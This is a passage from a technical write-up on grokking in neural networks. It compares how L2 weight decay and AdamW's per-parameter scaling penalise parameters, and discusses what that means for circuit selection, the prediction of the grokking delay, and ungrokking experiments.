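with gᵢ the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that parameter. Every parameter has the same α, so the total penalty depends only on the parameter norm.

AdamW works differently. Leaving out a small constant, it changes each parameter by

−η(mᵢ/√vᵢ + λθᵢ),

where mᵢ is a running average of recent slopes and vᵢ a running average of their squares. It comes to rest where mᵢ = −λ√vᵢ·θᵢ. In effect, each parameter has its own penalty strength, λ√vᵢ. If the recent slopes for one parameter are typically 100 times larger than for another, its penalty is 100 times stronger. These strengths also change during training, so AdamW does not minimize the loss in the efficiency argument, and Theorem D.4 does not strictly apply to it.

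The difference could affect which circuit training favors. When the slope for a parameter is steady, mᵢ/√vᵢ is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter's size can't settle much above 1/λ. AdamW then limits the largest parameter more directly than it limits the sum of squares. For example, a circuit with one parameter of 1 has a smaller ordinary norm than a circuit with four parameters of 0.6 (1 versus 1.2), but its largest parameter is bigger (1 versus 0.6).

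The mismatch with the theory comes from AdamW's separate scaling of each parameter's gradient. Separating weight decay from the gradient step does not cause it alone. With momentum but no such scaling, Kim's version with separate decay settles where gᵢ = −(1 − β)λθᵢ, which is the original condition with a smaller α. The same circuit therefore remains more efficient, although Kim shows that the norm takes 1/(1 − β) times as long to fall, or ten times as long for β = 0.9.

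That scaling also complicates predictions of the delay. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues say that their theorem about the falling norm does not extend to AdamW, because its gradient steps stay large after memorization, so they measured the rate instead. In one-layer transformers, the squared norm fell about four times more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. After setting two constants from one combination of settings, they used their formula to predict the delays of 26 other runs, with an average error of 17.7%. The group had earlier reported that AdamW made the norm fall 40% faster, but they were comparing the rate for the squared norm with ηλ. Weight decay alone shrinks the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ, so the earlier measurement also implies a slowdown, though a smaller one.

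Experiments can show how much the mismatch matters for the choice between circuits. In those of Varma and colleagues, the ordinary norm gave roughly the right dataset size for ungrokking, and the final accuracy hardly depended on weight decay. Both results suggest that the ordinary norm is a reasonable approximation for those networks. A direct check would repeat the ungrokking experiment with an optimizer that minimizes the stated loss. Simply replacing AdamW may not work. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, shrank all five networks' parameters almost to zero before they had memorized anything. Kim's networks grokked with momentum and a penalty in the loss, so the check should be feasible with other settings.
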